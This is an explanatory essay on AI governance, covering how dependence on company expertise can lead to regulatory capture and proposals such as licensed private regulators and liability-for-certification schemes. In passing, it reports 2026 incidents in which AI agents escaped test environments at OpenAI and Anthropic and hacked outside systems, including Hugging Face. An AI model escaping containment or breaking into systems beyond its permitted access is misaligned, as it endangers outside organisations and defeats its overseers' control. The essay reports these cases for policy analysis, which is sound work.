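# How AI companies come to fill the gap left by weak regulation, and why this is hard to reverse

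## What the loop is and what regulators need to know

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, company policies and public promises that steer how companies build and release artificial intelligence. The companies that build the most capable systems produce much of the governance for those systems themselves, and governments that want to write their own rules often have to ask these companies for the facts they need.

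In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, and broke into the systems of outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, the European Commission unit that enforces the EU's AI Act, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for more (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

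The regulator in this case had to get its evidence from the companies it was examining. Some writers see that kind of dependence as part of a cycle, the loop for short, which runs in four steps:

1. Companies hold most of the expertise about advanced AI, along with the models themselves and the records of how they behave.
2. Public bodies therefore cannot write detailed rules alone, or check alone whether anyone follows them.
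3. Companies supply what is missing: safety policies, tests, drafts of standards, advice to legislators.
4. With company rules in place, the demand for public capacity weakens, and so do the means to build it, which leaves the expertise with the companies.

There is good evidence that companies hold the expertise and supply many of the rules. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, contrasts AI with the early internet, whose protocols US federal agencies defined and whose foundations universities built with public money. Private laboratories built today's large language models without such a public framework, and industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024. Even where a strong public law exists, companies help fill in the details. The AI Act relies heavily on technical standards and codes of practice to turn broad requirements into concrete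 duties, and *Regulating AI Agents*, a 2026 analysis of the Act, finds that industry plays a substantial part in shaping both.

The weakening of public capacity is harder to establish. Without that weakening there is only dependence, which is common in technical fields. Wong, in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, describes how it might happen. Gaps in regulation give companies an incentive to write their own principles, which can become the industry norm and then the basis of legislation. Lawmakers who lack expertise come to depend on the industry and feel pressure to leave decisions to it. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes a similar dynamic, in which gaps increase reliance on self-regulation and private influence reinforces it.

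Regulators' capacity could shrink along with the demand for regulation, because an agency that never inspects a model never trains inspectors. Wong describes this risk but does not measure it. The European case does not fit this part of the account well, since the AI Office took the voluntary documents, found them inadequate and used its legal powers to ask for more.

### Four things a regulator needs

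A regulator needs information about the activity it regulates, people who can interpret that information, legal authority to act on it, and independence from the companies concerned. What goes wrong depends on which of these is missing.

A regulator needs information to tell whether anyone has broken a rule. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the AI Office demand that information, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power as the foundation of the enforcement system, because the office can't judge compliance until it knows what a model can do and how its developer trained it.

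The underlying problem is usually called information asymmetry, which means that the company knows more than the regulator about what is being regulated. Documents only partly reduce it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper sceptical of new technology regulation, argues that even an agency's own engineers would lack the most relevant knowledge, because it is local and tacit. This knowledge concerns how users behave, how firms adjust their algorithms once in service, and how firms weigh one goal against another.

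Kim adds that the companies do not fully understand their models either; they build larger ones, observe what emerges and adjust. A power to demand documents is of little use when nobody has the answer. Someone has to run new tests to find it, and a regulator that cannot run them must wait for the company to do so.

A government can also have the facts and the law and still fail because it lacks people who understand them. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed AI policy experts about industry influence. Grantmakers at a technology foundation cited Facebook, whose platform had enabled racially targeted housing advertisements. They said companies had been able to break all sorts of existing rules, sometimes for about ten years, because enforcers "didn't understand what was happening" and lacked the capacity to apply old rules to a new industry.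 In their view, each year without enforcement made its absence more normal. This is close to the loop's last step, though it comes from one interview and concerns social media.

A regulator without legal authority can only ask companies to cooperate. The Next Web reported that the EU sought access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, for months before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it. During the wait, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted a Commission spokesperson who could promise only that the Commission would secure access, if it needed it, once its enforcement powers began in August. Those powers strengthened the Commission's bargaining position, because a company now risks a fine solely for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation.

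Regulators' legal authority also has limits. The AI Act exempts research, and the agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the law covers the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of that question, which more documents or better engineers would not settle.

A regulator without independence may have everything else it needs and use it for the industry's benefit. The US Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling until the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, had scientists on its staff and the power to grant or refuse permits. It let BP and dozens of other companies drill in the Gulf of Mexico without first getting the legally required permits to assess threats to endangered species. Current and former staff scientists said the agency overruled and altered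 their reports when they found a high risk of an accident.

Regulatory capacity consists of staff, expertise, money, access and legal authority. It is separate from independence, since an agency with ample capacity can still serve the industry's interests. An agency that is independent of the industry can also lack the capacity to act.

### Capture and absence

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A rule that a company lobbied for is not capture if it benefits the public. A bad policy that officials adopt by mistake, without industry influence, is not capture either, even if the industry profits from it.

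The outcome can be a rule too weak to work, a rule too strict for newcomers to meet (the pattern in economist George Stigler's 1971 theory), or a good rule that officials enforce against some companies and not others. Capture doesn't require bribery. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that it often works through differences in expertise, the "revolving door" of people moving between government and industry jobs, and the power to decide which problems officials discuss.

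Industry participation alone therefore does not prove capture, since helpful and harmful participation might look much the same from outside. Wei and colleagues regard some participation as inevitable and desirable because it gives regulators technical expertise and a view of what companies are doing. Suppose an engineer at an AI company tells a regulator that a proposed safety test would miss the hazard it targets, and the regulator adopts a better one. The company has influenced policy and made the public safer. Now suppose the company holds back results that would have justified a stricter rule, and the regulator settles for a lax one. This is information capture, a form of capture in which companies control or select the information policymakers rely on, or flood them with it.

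That makes the test hard to apply. People disagree about what the public interest requires. Across 17 interviews, the experts named 14 distinct goals for AI regulation. Influence is also hard to trace because most information about it is not public. Most of the interviewees did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI reflected capture, though many worried about the level of industry influence. Wei and colleagues warn against premature accusations of capture. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, so they don't cover what has happened since.

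A governance vacuum is a different failure, in which an activity that needs public oversight has no effective public rules, or no body able to apply them. American federal policy comes close to this. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Executive Order 14179 left a vacuum when it revoked the previous administration's AI safety requirements in January 2025, and a California law, SB 53, has partly filled it.

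Congress has not supplied a replacement. A draft Senate bill would have put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), but the bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September 2026 (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). At about the same time, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Meanwhile, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

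None of this establishes capture, because a vacuum can also arise without it. Legislators may block a bill out of conviction, party tactics or fear of losing ground to China, and a government may prefer cooperation because it thinks cooperation works better. Lobbying may have mattered too, but establishing capture would require showing that lobbying produced the outcome. Capture is still a serious possibility, since the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried most about capture that leads to weak regulation or none.

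Absent and captured regulators need different remedies. An absent regulator needs a statute, a budget and staff. A captured regulator that gets these without becoming more independent may only become a more powerful ally of the industry.

### Frontier developers and the rules that apply to them

Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The nearest category in EU law is the provider of a general-purpose AI model "with systemic risk". These providers have more duties than other model developers. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), they must also evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and meet cybersecurity requirements.

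The instruments that governments and companies use differ in who can enforce them:

- A statute binds everyone within its scope, and a public body can punish violations. The AI Act is one, and the AI Office has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.
- An executive order directs the government's own agencies, and a later president can revoke it. It may also contain requests to companies: an order of June 2026 asks them to give the US government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026).
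- A technical standard specifies how to meet or measure a requirement, such as the accuracy a system should reach. It has legal effect only when a law or contract gives it one.
- A voluntary commitment is a promise by companies about their own conduct that no public authority can enforce as law. Companies' own safety policies belong here, as do the pledges that six companies made at the White House in September 2026, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports are still voluntary.

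Voluntary commitments are limited even when everyone who makes them acts in good faith. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that an industry body can bind its members, but not a company that stays out or a person who modifies a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are free to download.

### Four positions, four questions

People who accept that companies know more than governments still disagree about what follows. They hold, broadly, one of four positions:

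- Dependence on company expertise leads to capture, because officials who get their facts from an industry come to see both the problems and the remedies as the industry does.
- Companies and private bodies should take the lead, as the title of the talk *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* has it, because they have the knowledge and can revise their rules faster than a legislature can.
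- Regulation is itself the route to capture, since a government that regulates what it does not understand must turn for advice to dominant companies, which, as *Law Proofing the Future* stresses, have interests of their own.
- Governments can build the capacity they lack without matching the companies' research, much as they set safety conditions for genetically modified crops in the 1990s without rival biotechnology programmes, a precedent that Kim recommends.

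Much of this disagreement is about facts. One question is how far governments depend on company expertise, and whether they could end that dependence by hiring or training their own experts. If the knowledge that matters cannot leave the firms, the case for building public capacity is weaker. Another question is whether dependence changes the rules that governments write. The argument that dependence leads to capture assumes it does, but officials who take a company's advice can sometimes still decide against the company.

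Regulators need to know whether company rules survive commercial pressure when no public body enforces them, because private leadership is attractive only if they do. Regulators also need to know whether voluntary rules reduce the demand for public ones, an effect known as displacement, or give legislators a draft to work from. If voluntary rules mostly serve as a draft, governments may depend heavily on companies for years without being caught in a loop.

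## The case that dependence on company expertise leads to capture

According to this argument, dependence on company expertise can lead to capture even when no one takes a bribe or acts in bad faith. An official who wants to do a good job, but has to learn about AI mostly from the people who build it, may write rules that suit the industry and sincerely believe those rules serve the public.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, makes this case bluntly in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. It takes the safety research agreements that the US AI Safety Institute signed in August 2024 as a sign that the government had come to regulate AI "in lockstep with and led by industry-centered expertise". But large parts of the industry fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the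 largest companies for a narrow class of advanced models.

*Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) describes a broader shift of economic and political power from governments to companies. The people who use AI have an interest in making it safer but almost no leverage over the companies, which have little interest in restraining themselves where that would cut their profits. Governments could act for the users, but outside the EU most have hesitated to pass new laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage. When they have tried to apply existing antitrust and intellectual property law, company lawyers have badly outmatched the governments' lawyers.

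*Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) stresses that states still control markets and strategic inputs, and gives US export controls on advanced chips as an example. But private firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it, and they increasingly control the expertise that effective governance depends on. A government may therefore have the power to stop a dangerous model but still need the developer to tell it that the model is dangerous.

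Chesterman's argument explains why capture is likely but does not show that any particular rule resulted from it. The argument also allows that a government may have the political will to act against powerful companies. Chesterman notes that between 2020 and 2023 China broke up some of its largest technology companies and accepted enormous losses in their market value.

### What the experts named

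The interviews by Wei and colleagues give more detail on how influence might work. The interviewers showed each expert a list of mechanisms, asked for any that were missing, and asked which mattered most in AI policy. This table gives the results for advocacy and for five mechanisms that depend more directly on expertise.

| Mechanism | What companies do | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
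| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems, measures and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials in meetings, hearings and court filings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, who may then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold, select or distort information | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
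| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

These figures record the perceptions of experts in government, research and civil society. Wei and colleagues approached nobody then employed by a developer of general-purpose AI. Showing the experts a list may also have prompted some answers. The counts suggest where informed outsiders saw influence, but don't measure how much any mechanism changed a policy.

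### Choosing the questions

A company can set the agenda without saying anything false. Interviewees said that companies regularly warn policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China, or present safety and innovation as a choice between the two. Companies also hold workshops for policymakers on the risks of AI, where they can suggest which risks are important. An AI ethics researcher thought that the focus on text and image generation had drawn attention away from police, military and surveillance uses. The researcher said that when someone raises those uses, companies tend to reply that they are not involved.

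Companies can also influence how officials measure a problem. One interviewee complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the main test of ethical AI. An official who adopts this test will see progress when a developer does well on it, even if the developer's products worsen economic inequality or disrupt the labour market.

Technical debate also favours the companies. One expert compared debating AI policy on engineering grounds to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics, since the military knows more of the statistics and can always produce new ones. Such a debate may shut out civil society groups that have a stake in the outcome but no engineers. Still, Wei and colleagues point out that technical discussion can improve regulation, and that a more moderate rule is sometimes better.

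Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examine how companies use safety work to set the agenda. They borrow legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. Much of the paper concerns avoidance, such as using synthetic data to escape privacy rules. But they count safety evaluations, the tests companies run to find out what a model can do, among the tools for changing the law.

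In their account, companies promise to adopt certain safeguards if an evaluation shows that a model has reached a given level of capability. The companies describe the evaluations as rigorous, which makes the promise look like adequate regulation. They also describe the science of evaluation as "nascent", which makes binding rules look premature and more research look like the sensible priority. The research then makes the evaluations more credible, and so the voluntary promises too.

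Yew and Judge find both halves of this argument in the companies' own documents. OpenAI's safety framework refers to "science-backed" evaluations, but in 2023 the company told the US government that the science of evaluating AI risks was nascent. In a 2024 letter about SB 1047, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also cited the early state of this science as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early".

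The companies may well be right that the science of evaluations is young, and Yew and Judge don't argue that evaluations are useless. A detailed statute could lock in bad tests. But if the tests are too immature to support a law, they are also a weak basis for assurances that voluntary policies are enough. The documents show that companies made the argument, but it is harder to show that it changed a legislator's mind. Google, for instance, asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, and the final Act includes such an exemption, with exceptions, but legislators may have wanted it anyway.

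### Withholding and flooding

Even after officials decide what to ask, companies can choose which answers to give. Interviewees observed that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. They said that companies reveal little about their training data, and that some companies claim to have no information about their data suppliers' labour practices. One expert worried that companies could respond slowly to official inquiries. Another said that companies publicise selected examples of responsible use to suggest that there is less need for regulation.

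Companies would find it harder to capture a regulator that had information from other sources. In *Foundations for the Future*, a paper on designing public institutions for AI, Stix (2021) warns that if regulators have no technical facilities of their own, companies can become policymakers' only source of information and shape the rules to their own interests. Even a regulator that receives company documents may see only the ones that make the company look good, unless it has the legal power to demand the rest.

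Too much information can disable a regulator as much as too little. Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes this problem in American rulemaking, with pollution and toxic chemicals as the main examples. Wagner uses "information capture" to mean the excessive use of information to gain control over a regulatory decision, which is narrower than Wei and colleagues' use of the term.

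The process starts with the wide access to agency decisions that US law has given the public since the 1970s. Agencies must consider all the input they receive on a proposed rule, and almost nothing requires participants to keep their submissions short or relevant. An industry with enough lawyers and engineers can send letters, memoranda, formal comments and petitions for as long as the rulemaking lasts, and agency staff have to deal with them all.

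Groups representing the general public don't have the resources to read everything, so many of them stop taking part. The agency then hears mostly from the industry, with few participants left to point out which material is irrelevant or wrong. In Wagner's account, one side can win by exhausting its opponents without persuading them.

Wagner makes what is probably the clearest case for capture without corruption, arguing that it can happen even when officials are determined to resist and even when the dominant participants aren't trying to manipulate anyone. A company may send 800 pages because its lawyers think a future court case might depend on page 600, but the effect on an overworked agency is the same as if the company had meant to overwhelm it.

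There is little sign so far of AI companies flooding regulators with information. Only one interviewee raised it, citing the many industry comments on a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Wei and colleagues call that a limited example. The timing may partly explain why it came up so rarely. In early 2024, no US agency was enforcing rules written for general-purpose AI, so companies had less reason to flood regulators. Detailed technical rulemaking on AI would create the conditions that Wagner describes.

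### Deference and careers

Officials also have to decide whom to believe, and on an unfamiliar subject they may judge the speaker more than the argument. This can lead regulators to think like the industry, which scholars call cultural or cognitive capture. According to Wei and colleagues, it can happen because officials favour people they see as members of their own group, people they know socially, or people whose status they respect.

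In AI, the interviewees worried most about the influence that industry executives gain from their status. They said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as out of date and present "the builders" as the people who understand the technology. These executives suggest that anyone who understood AI well enough would stop fearing it. This makes working in the industry the test of expertise and gives officials a reason to discount critics before hearing them. Some elected officials also like being close to a famous technology executive.

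Policymakers find it hard to avoid deferring to company experts, because those experts often know a great deal. A former congressional staffer recalled a cryptocurrency hearing where former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime represented an exchange. They mixed useful information with points that fitted the company's goals, and a listener would have needed independent knowledge to separate the two.

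But the evidence for a shared outlook in AI is weaker than the theory might suggest. None of the interviewees thought that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as the legal scholar James Kwak argues they did with finance. The interviewees described something closer to admiration.

The revolving door between government and industry can strengthen these ties. Few people understand both AI and government, so companies want to hire the officials who work on the first AI rules, while agencies looking for expertise have to recruit from the industry. One interviewee compared this to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when that field was also new, and saw few credible leaders in AI who had no industry ties and wouldn't seek an industry job after government. An official who hopes to work in the industry later might hesitate to antagonise a potential employer, even without a job offer.

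Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry. After co-founding the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. Another interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had joined Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.

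In both cases, former officials or their new employers had good access to policymakers, but neither case shows what that access achieved. The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered at the time. Closing the revolving door would also have drawbacks, since governments need people who know how the companies work.

Companies can also help pay for expertise inside government. Some interviewees said outside money funds certain technical posts, including posts for congressional staff. One thought additional technical staff made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could reflect industry influence or better-informed lawmaking, and we can't tell which from this observation alone.

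### Research that depends on company resources

A government that distrusts company experts can turn to universities, but many academics depend on the same companies. Large AI models require computing power that most universities can't afford, so researchers who want to study them often need a company's help. One think-tank leader told Wei and colleagues that this dependence favours research useful to whoever owns the infrastructure.

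*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reviews other ties between companies and universities. Companies sponsor leading conferences on the harms of algorithms, as well as doctoral programmes, and pay academics who hold a second post in industry while publishing under their university's name. The paper cites research on how such ties can skew findings, for instance when companies publish internal research selectively or choose which outsiders to work with.

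A company can influence what officials read without changing any researcher's mind. Suppose ten honest researchers study the risks of AI and two believe that voluntary standards are sufficient. If a company gives those two more computing power, larger laboratories and seats on advisory boards, they will probably publish more and become better known. An official who reads the literature will then see their view more often than its support among researchers justifies. Wei and colleagues describe this kind of selection, in which companies promote people who already agree with them.

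Taking a company's money doesn't always lead people to agree with it, however. One interviewee recalled asking a small group at a conference on algorithmic fairness, all of them very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. A large share said they had, which shows how common industry ties are, even among critics.

### Counting capture in the news

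Birhane and colleagues also tried to map capture more systematically. They listed 27 mechanisms, drawing on earlier research and on ten months of weekly meetings in which seven experts discussed news about AI regulation. The list goes well beyond expertise to include bribery, political contributions, disregard for existing laws, lobbying, the revolving door and research funding.

The team then applied the list to 100 news articles. It drew 25 at random from a collection the experts had assembled and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. It found 249 instances of the mechanisms, 79 in the experts' articles and 170 in the Reuters articles. Eleven of the Reuters articles contained none.

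The results depend heavily on how the team chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the experts collected but 3 percent of those from Reuters. The revolving door appeared in 24 percent of the experts' articles and 5 percent of the Reuters articles. The experts were looking for stories about regulation and capture, so the Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary coverage. But even those figures cover only what Reuters reported, and private influence rarely makes the news.

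The mechanisms were also hard to recognise. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and left out cases they couldn't agree on. The final list is more carefully chosen as a result, but another team working from the same articles might well produce a different total.

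The label "government adopting industry framing" is also hard to apply. A minister who says that regulation could harm competitiveness may have taken that view from industry or reached it independently, and a news article will seldom show which.

Birhane and colleagues call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but their data don't support that conclusion on their own. They acknowledge that the study doesn't measure the extent of capture or link its mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. Like the interviews by Wei and colleagues, the study is evidence that people perceive or report many kinds of influence. Neither study compares the rules governments adopted with those they would have adopted without that influence. Research on public comments, lobbying and campaign money comes closer to that comparison.

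### A regulator that learns nothing

An example shows how dependence could produce bad decisions without corruption. Suppose that 40 of every 100 new models are high-risk and the rest are low-risk. A regulator must decide whether to require a safeguard for each one. It can err by not requiring the safeguard for a high-risk model or by requiring it for a low-risk one, and it considers both mistakes equally bad.

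Each company knows how risky its own model is but always says the risk is low. The regulator knows they all do this, so it learns nothing from what they say. It has only its prior belief that any given model has a 40 percent chance of being high-risk. Since low risk is more likely, the regulator requires no safeguard and is wrong 40 percent of the time.

This regulator is honest, reasons correctly, and isn't gullible, since the company's statement has no effect on its decision. The harm comes from the information it never receives. If companies told the truth, the regulator would make no mistakes.

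Now suppose the regulator has an independent test that catches half of the high-risk models and never gives a false alarm. Out of 100 models, the test identifies 20 of the 40 that are high-risk, and the regulator requires safeguards for them. The other 20 are among the remaining 80 models, each of which has a 25 percent chance of being high-risk, so the regulator still requires no safeguards for those. Its error rate has fallen from 40 to 20 percent, even though it still knows far less than the companies.

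The test becomes more valuable if the regulator can punish false statements. Consider a company with a high-risk model that cares only about cost. If it tells the truth, it pays for the safeguard, and if it lies, it has an even chance of paying either nothing or the price of the safeguard plus a fine. Telling the truth is cheaper on average whenever the fine is larger than the cost of the safeguard. With a large enough fine, this imperfect test could bring the error rate close to zero.

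Deferring to companies can leave a regulator worse off than having no information from them. Suppose 60 of every 100 models are high-risk, but the companies say that none are. A regulator that ignored the companies and required safeguards for every model would be wrong about 40 of them. If it trusted the companies and required no safeguards, it would be wrong about 60.

### When silence counts against the company

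The argument that dependence leads to capture is weakest when companies hold evidence that a regulator can check. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why people with private information, such as sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it to buyers, may find that information hard to hide.

In the original example, 40 of every 100 models are high-risk. Suppose that every company has a reliable test result, which it can show or withhold but can't fake. Companies with low-risk models will show their results to avoid suspicion. The regulator can then infer that any company that stays silent has a high-risk model, and can require a safeguard. It makes no mistakes, even though it hasn't run any tests itself.

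The same reasoning works with more than two levels of risk. If models receive grades from A to E, companies with an A will reveal it. Silence then suggests a B at best, so companies with a B will want to reveal theirs too, and so on down the scale, until only companies with an E have no reason to reveal it.

If this holds, a regulator must be able to verify what the companies disclose and act when they disclose nothing, but it doesn't need to match their expertise. However, the result depends on conditions that AI regulation may not meet.

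One condition is that the regulator knows the company has the evidence. Suppose only some companies have tested their models, and the regulator can't tell which. A silent company may then have a bad result or no result at all. In the example, if fewer than a third of companies have run the test, most of the silent ones have low-risk models. The regulator goes back to requiring no safeguard from them, and its error rate returns to 40 percent. Companies would then benefit from not testing, or from leaving the regulator unsure whether they had.

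This makes the claims of ignorance about data suppliers' labour practices more important than they might seem. A regulator can't infer much from a company's silence if the company may really not know. A legal duty to run certain tests and keep the results would remove that excuse. Such a duty wouldn't help where nobody yet knows how to test for a danger, which is a serious limitation given Kim's point that developers don't fully understand their own models.

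The evidence also has to be checkable. If experts can't agree on what a test result means, a company can't prove that its model is safe, and the regulator learns very little from the company's failure to do so. Better evaluation methods could therefore strengthen regulators, even when companies pay for the research and cite the field's immaturity to argue for delay.

Regulators also need the authority and the time to respond. If an agency must prove danger before it can impose a safeguard, it can't act just because a company stays silent. And an agency with 10,000 pages to read may not notice what is missing from them, so a company that can no longer safely stay silent can still protect itself by flooding the agency with documents.

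Verification is less effective against agenda-setting, where companies influence which questions regulators ask. A company might disclose every result from a test of whether its model helps people build weapons, and the regulator might verify them all, while nobody tests how police forces use the same model. The regulator also needs staff who know enough to identify questions the company hasn't raised.

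## The case that companies and private bodies should take the lead

If regulators don't know enough to ask the right questions, they could let those with the knowledge write the first rules. In the 2018 talk *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, Jade Leung argued that governments are badly placed to lead while the rules for AI are still taking shape, and that the private laboratories building the technology are better placed. Leung also thought the laboratories could have good commercial reasons to write rules that serve the public.

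Much of the argument is that AI changes faster than legislation can. A law written for today's AI may soon be out of date, and a government that can't tell where the technology is heading tends either to restrict it out of fear or to act too late. AI labs see new results as they arrive and can adjust their rules to match. They also operate in many countries at once, while a legislature's authority stops at the border.

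Leung gave examples of company practices that later became public policy. Companies that make DNA to order began screening orders for customers who might misuse it, and this became US policy a couple of years after most American suppliers had started doing it. IBM and another firm did much of the early research that brought strong encryption to market, and their work largely became the American standard. In such cases, a government can adopt rules that companies have already tried out.

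Leung's case relies on companies' self-interest rather than their kindness. It assumes that they want profits and that badly designed regulation is expensive for them, as blanket bans on some biotechnology products have been. A company can avoid that expense by doing in advance what a sensible government would require. Customers and employees can also punish a company that ignores public values, and in 2018 Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all recently faced such a backlash over AI. Companies also need working markets and stable societies, so a far-sighted company has a reason to prevent disasters.

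This argument is in some tension with Leung's description of government as slow. Companies will regulate themselves to head off the government only if they expect it to act, and they may not expect that of a slow one. Leung could answer that even an ignorant government can impose a ban. But to avoid a ban, a company only has to look safe to officials, and that may be easier than being safe if the officials can't tell the difference. Public pressure is uneven too. When asked why technology companies had made different choices about working with the government, Leung said that some care about safety and ethics while others don't and "can get away with it".

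Leung wanted the private sector to lead in the early stages, within a system that remained accountable to the public. Leung did not claim that companies were enough. They can't pass laws, and independent organisations are often better at monitoring compliance.

### Adding an outside consequence

Under plain self-regulation, a company writes its own rules and judges whether it has followed them, and nobody outside can penalize it for breaking them. Voluntary safety policies work this way. Inviting an outside assessor changes little if the company can ignore the findings.

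The assessor may also depend on the company for resources. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the hack using credits paid for by OpenAI. The computing for the investigation cost $400,000. METR may have been entirely rigorous, but OpenAI had no licence or legal protection that depended on the result.

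The most developed proposals for private governance are meant to supply that missing consequence by giving a public body power over the private experts who would do the technical work.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments require AI companies to buy regulation from licensed private regulators. Hadfield and Clark first published the idea in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be subject to such a scheme.

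Hadfield and Clark first argue that legislatures struggle to turn broad aims into technical requirements, a problem they call a technical deficit. Governments usually hand this problem to standards bodies, whose committees consist mostly of industry experts. Hadfield and Clark think this creates a democratic deficit, because private experts end up making political choices. Engineers could safely write the standards for steam boilers because everyone agreed that boilers on riverboats shouldn't explode, but there is no such agreement on what makes a hiring algorithm fair.

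The standards bodies haven't supplied the technical detail either. An international standard for managing AI tells a company to adopt objectives such as fairness, but leaves the company to work out what they require. Hadfield and Clark therefore reject the idea that industry should set its own goals. Their scheme divides the work as follows:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
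2. Private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits, apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every company in the field must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The private regulator sets requirements for its clients and monitors them. The government can authorise it to collect fines.
5. The government audits the results, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

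A private regulator of self-driving cars might require access to the data the cars produce, then use machine learning to spot behaviour that makes accidents more likely. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to encourage inventions like this. Engineers who now build AI could start firms that check it, and investors could back several approaches at once. Hadfield and Clark think public agencies are not good at developing new technology, even when they can hire the right people.

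They also describe how the scheme could apply to frontier models that might help someone build a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which would test the developer's models by trying to make them do harmful things. A public expert group would decide whether each applicant's methods justified "high confidence" that a model would not give terrorists new capabilities. The group would reassess licensed companies often at first, and could add more specific measures as the science improved.

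Red teaming supports Leung's claim that company practice can become a draft for public rules, because AI companies were already using it when US and EU rules began to refer to it. Hadfield and Clark want to move at least part of this testing out of the companies, so that governments decide what the tests must achieve.

The scheme could also make it easier to regulate developers that sell across borders. One private regulator could hold licences in several countries, each of which would set its own required outcomes. A developer might then need only one regulator to sell in all of them, and the countries wouldn't have to agree on a common standard.

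### Certification in return for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) draws on Hadfield and Clark but makes participation voluntary. The incentive for companies is protection from tort liability, the legal responsibility to compensate people for wrongful harm. For example, if a criminal used an AI model to defraud thousands of people, the victims might sue the developer, which is likely to have far more money than the criminal.

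Ball thinks lawsuits are a poor way to govern this kind of misuse. Judges and juries without technical expertise would set the first standards for AI, based on whichever cases happened to reach them. Liability usually depends on whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, but a general-purpose intelligence has so many uses that almost any misuse might seem foreseeable. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators don't have to compensate victims of phone fraud.

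In Ball's scheme, a legislature sets up a commission that licenses private governance bodies. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards and conducts yearly audits of the developers it certifies. A certified developer is immune from tort claims over misuse by its users. It loses this immunity if it behaves recklessly or deceitfully, or if the private body finds that it isn't meeting the standards. The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke their licences.

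The immunity doesn't cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, so OpenAI and Anthropic could still have faced lawsuits over the agents that escaped during testing in 2026. Ball also suggests weaker versions. One would protect developers only when the damage was below a threshold, such as $500 million. Another would have courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise.

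Ball prefers several private bodies to one public regulator partly for practical reasons. Congress may underfund even an agency that both parties support, and Ball cites the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips as an example. Companies may also share sensitive information more readily with a neutral private body than with an agency that could use it against them. Ball expects the private bodies to know less than the companies but more than a government regulator would.

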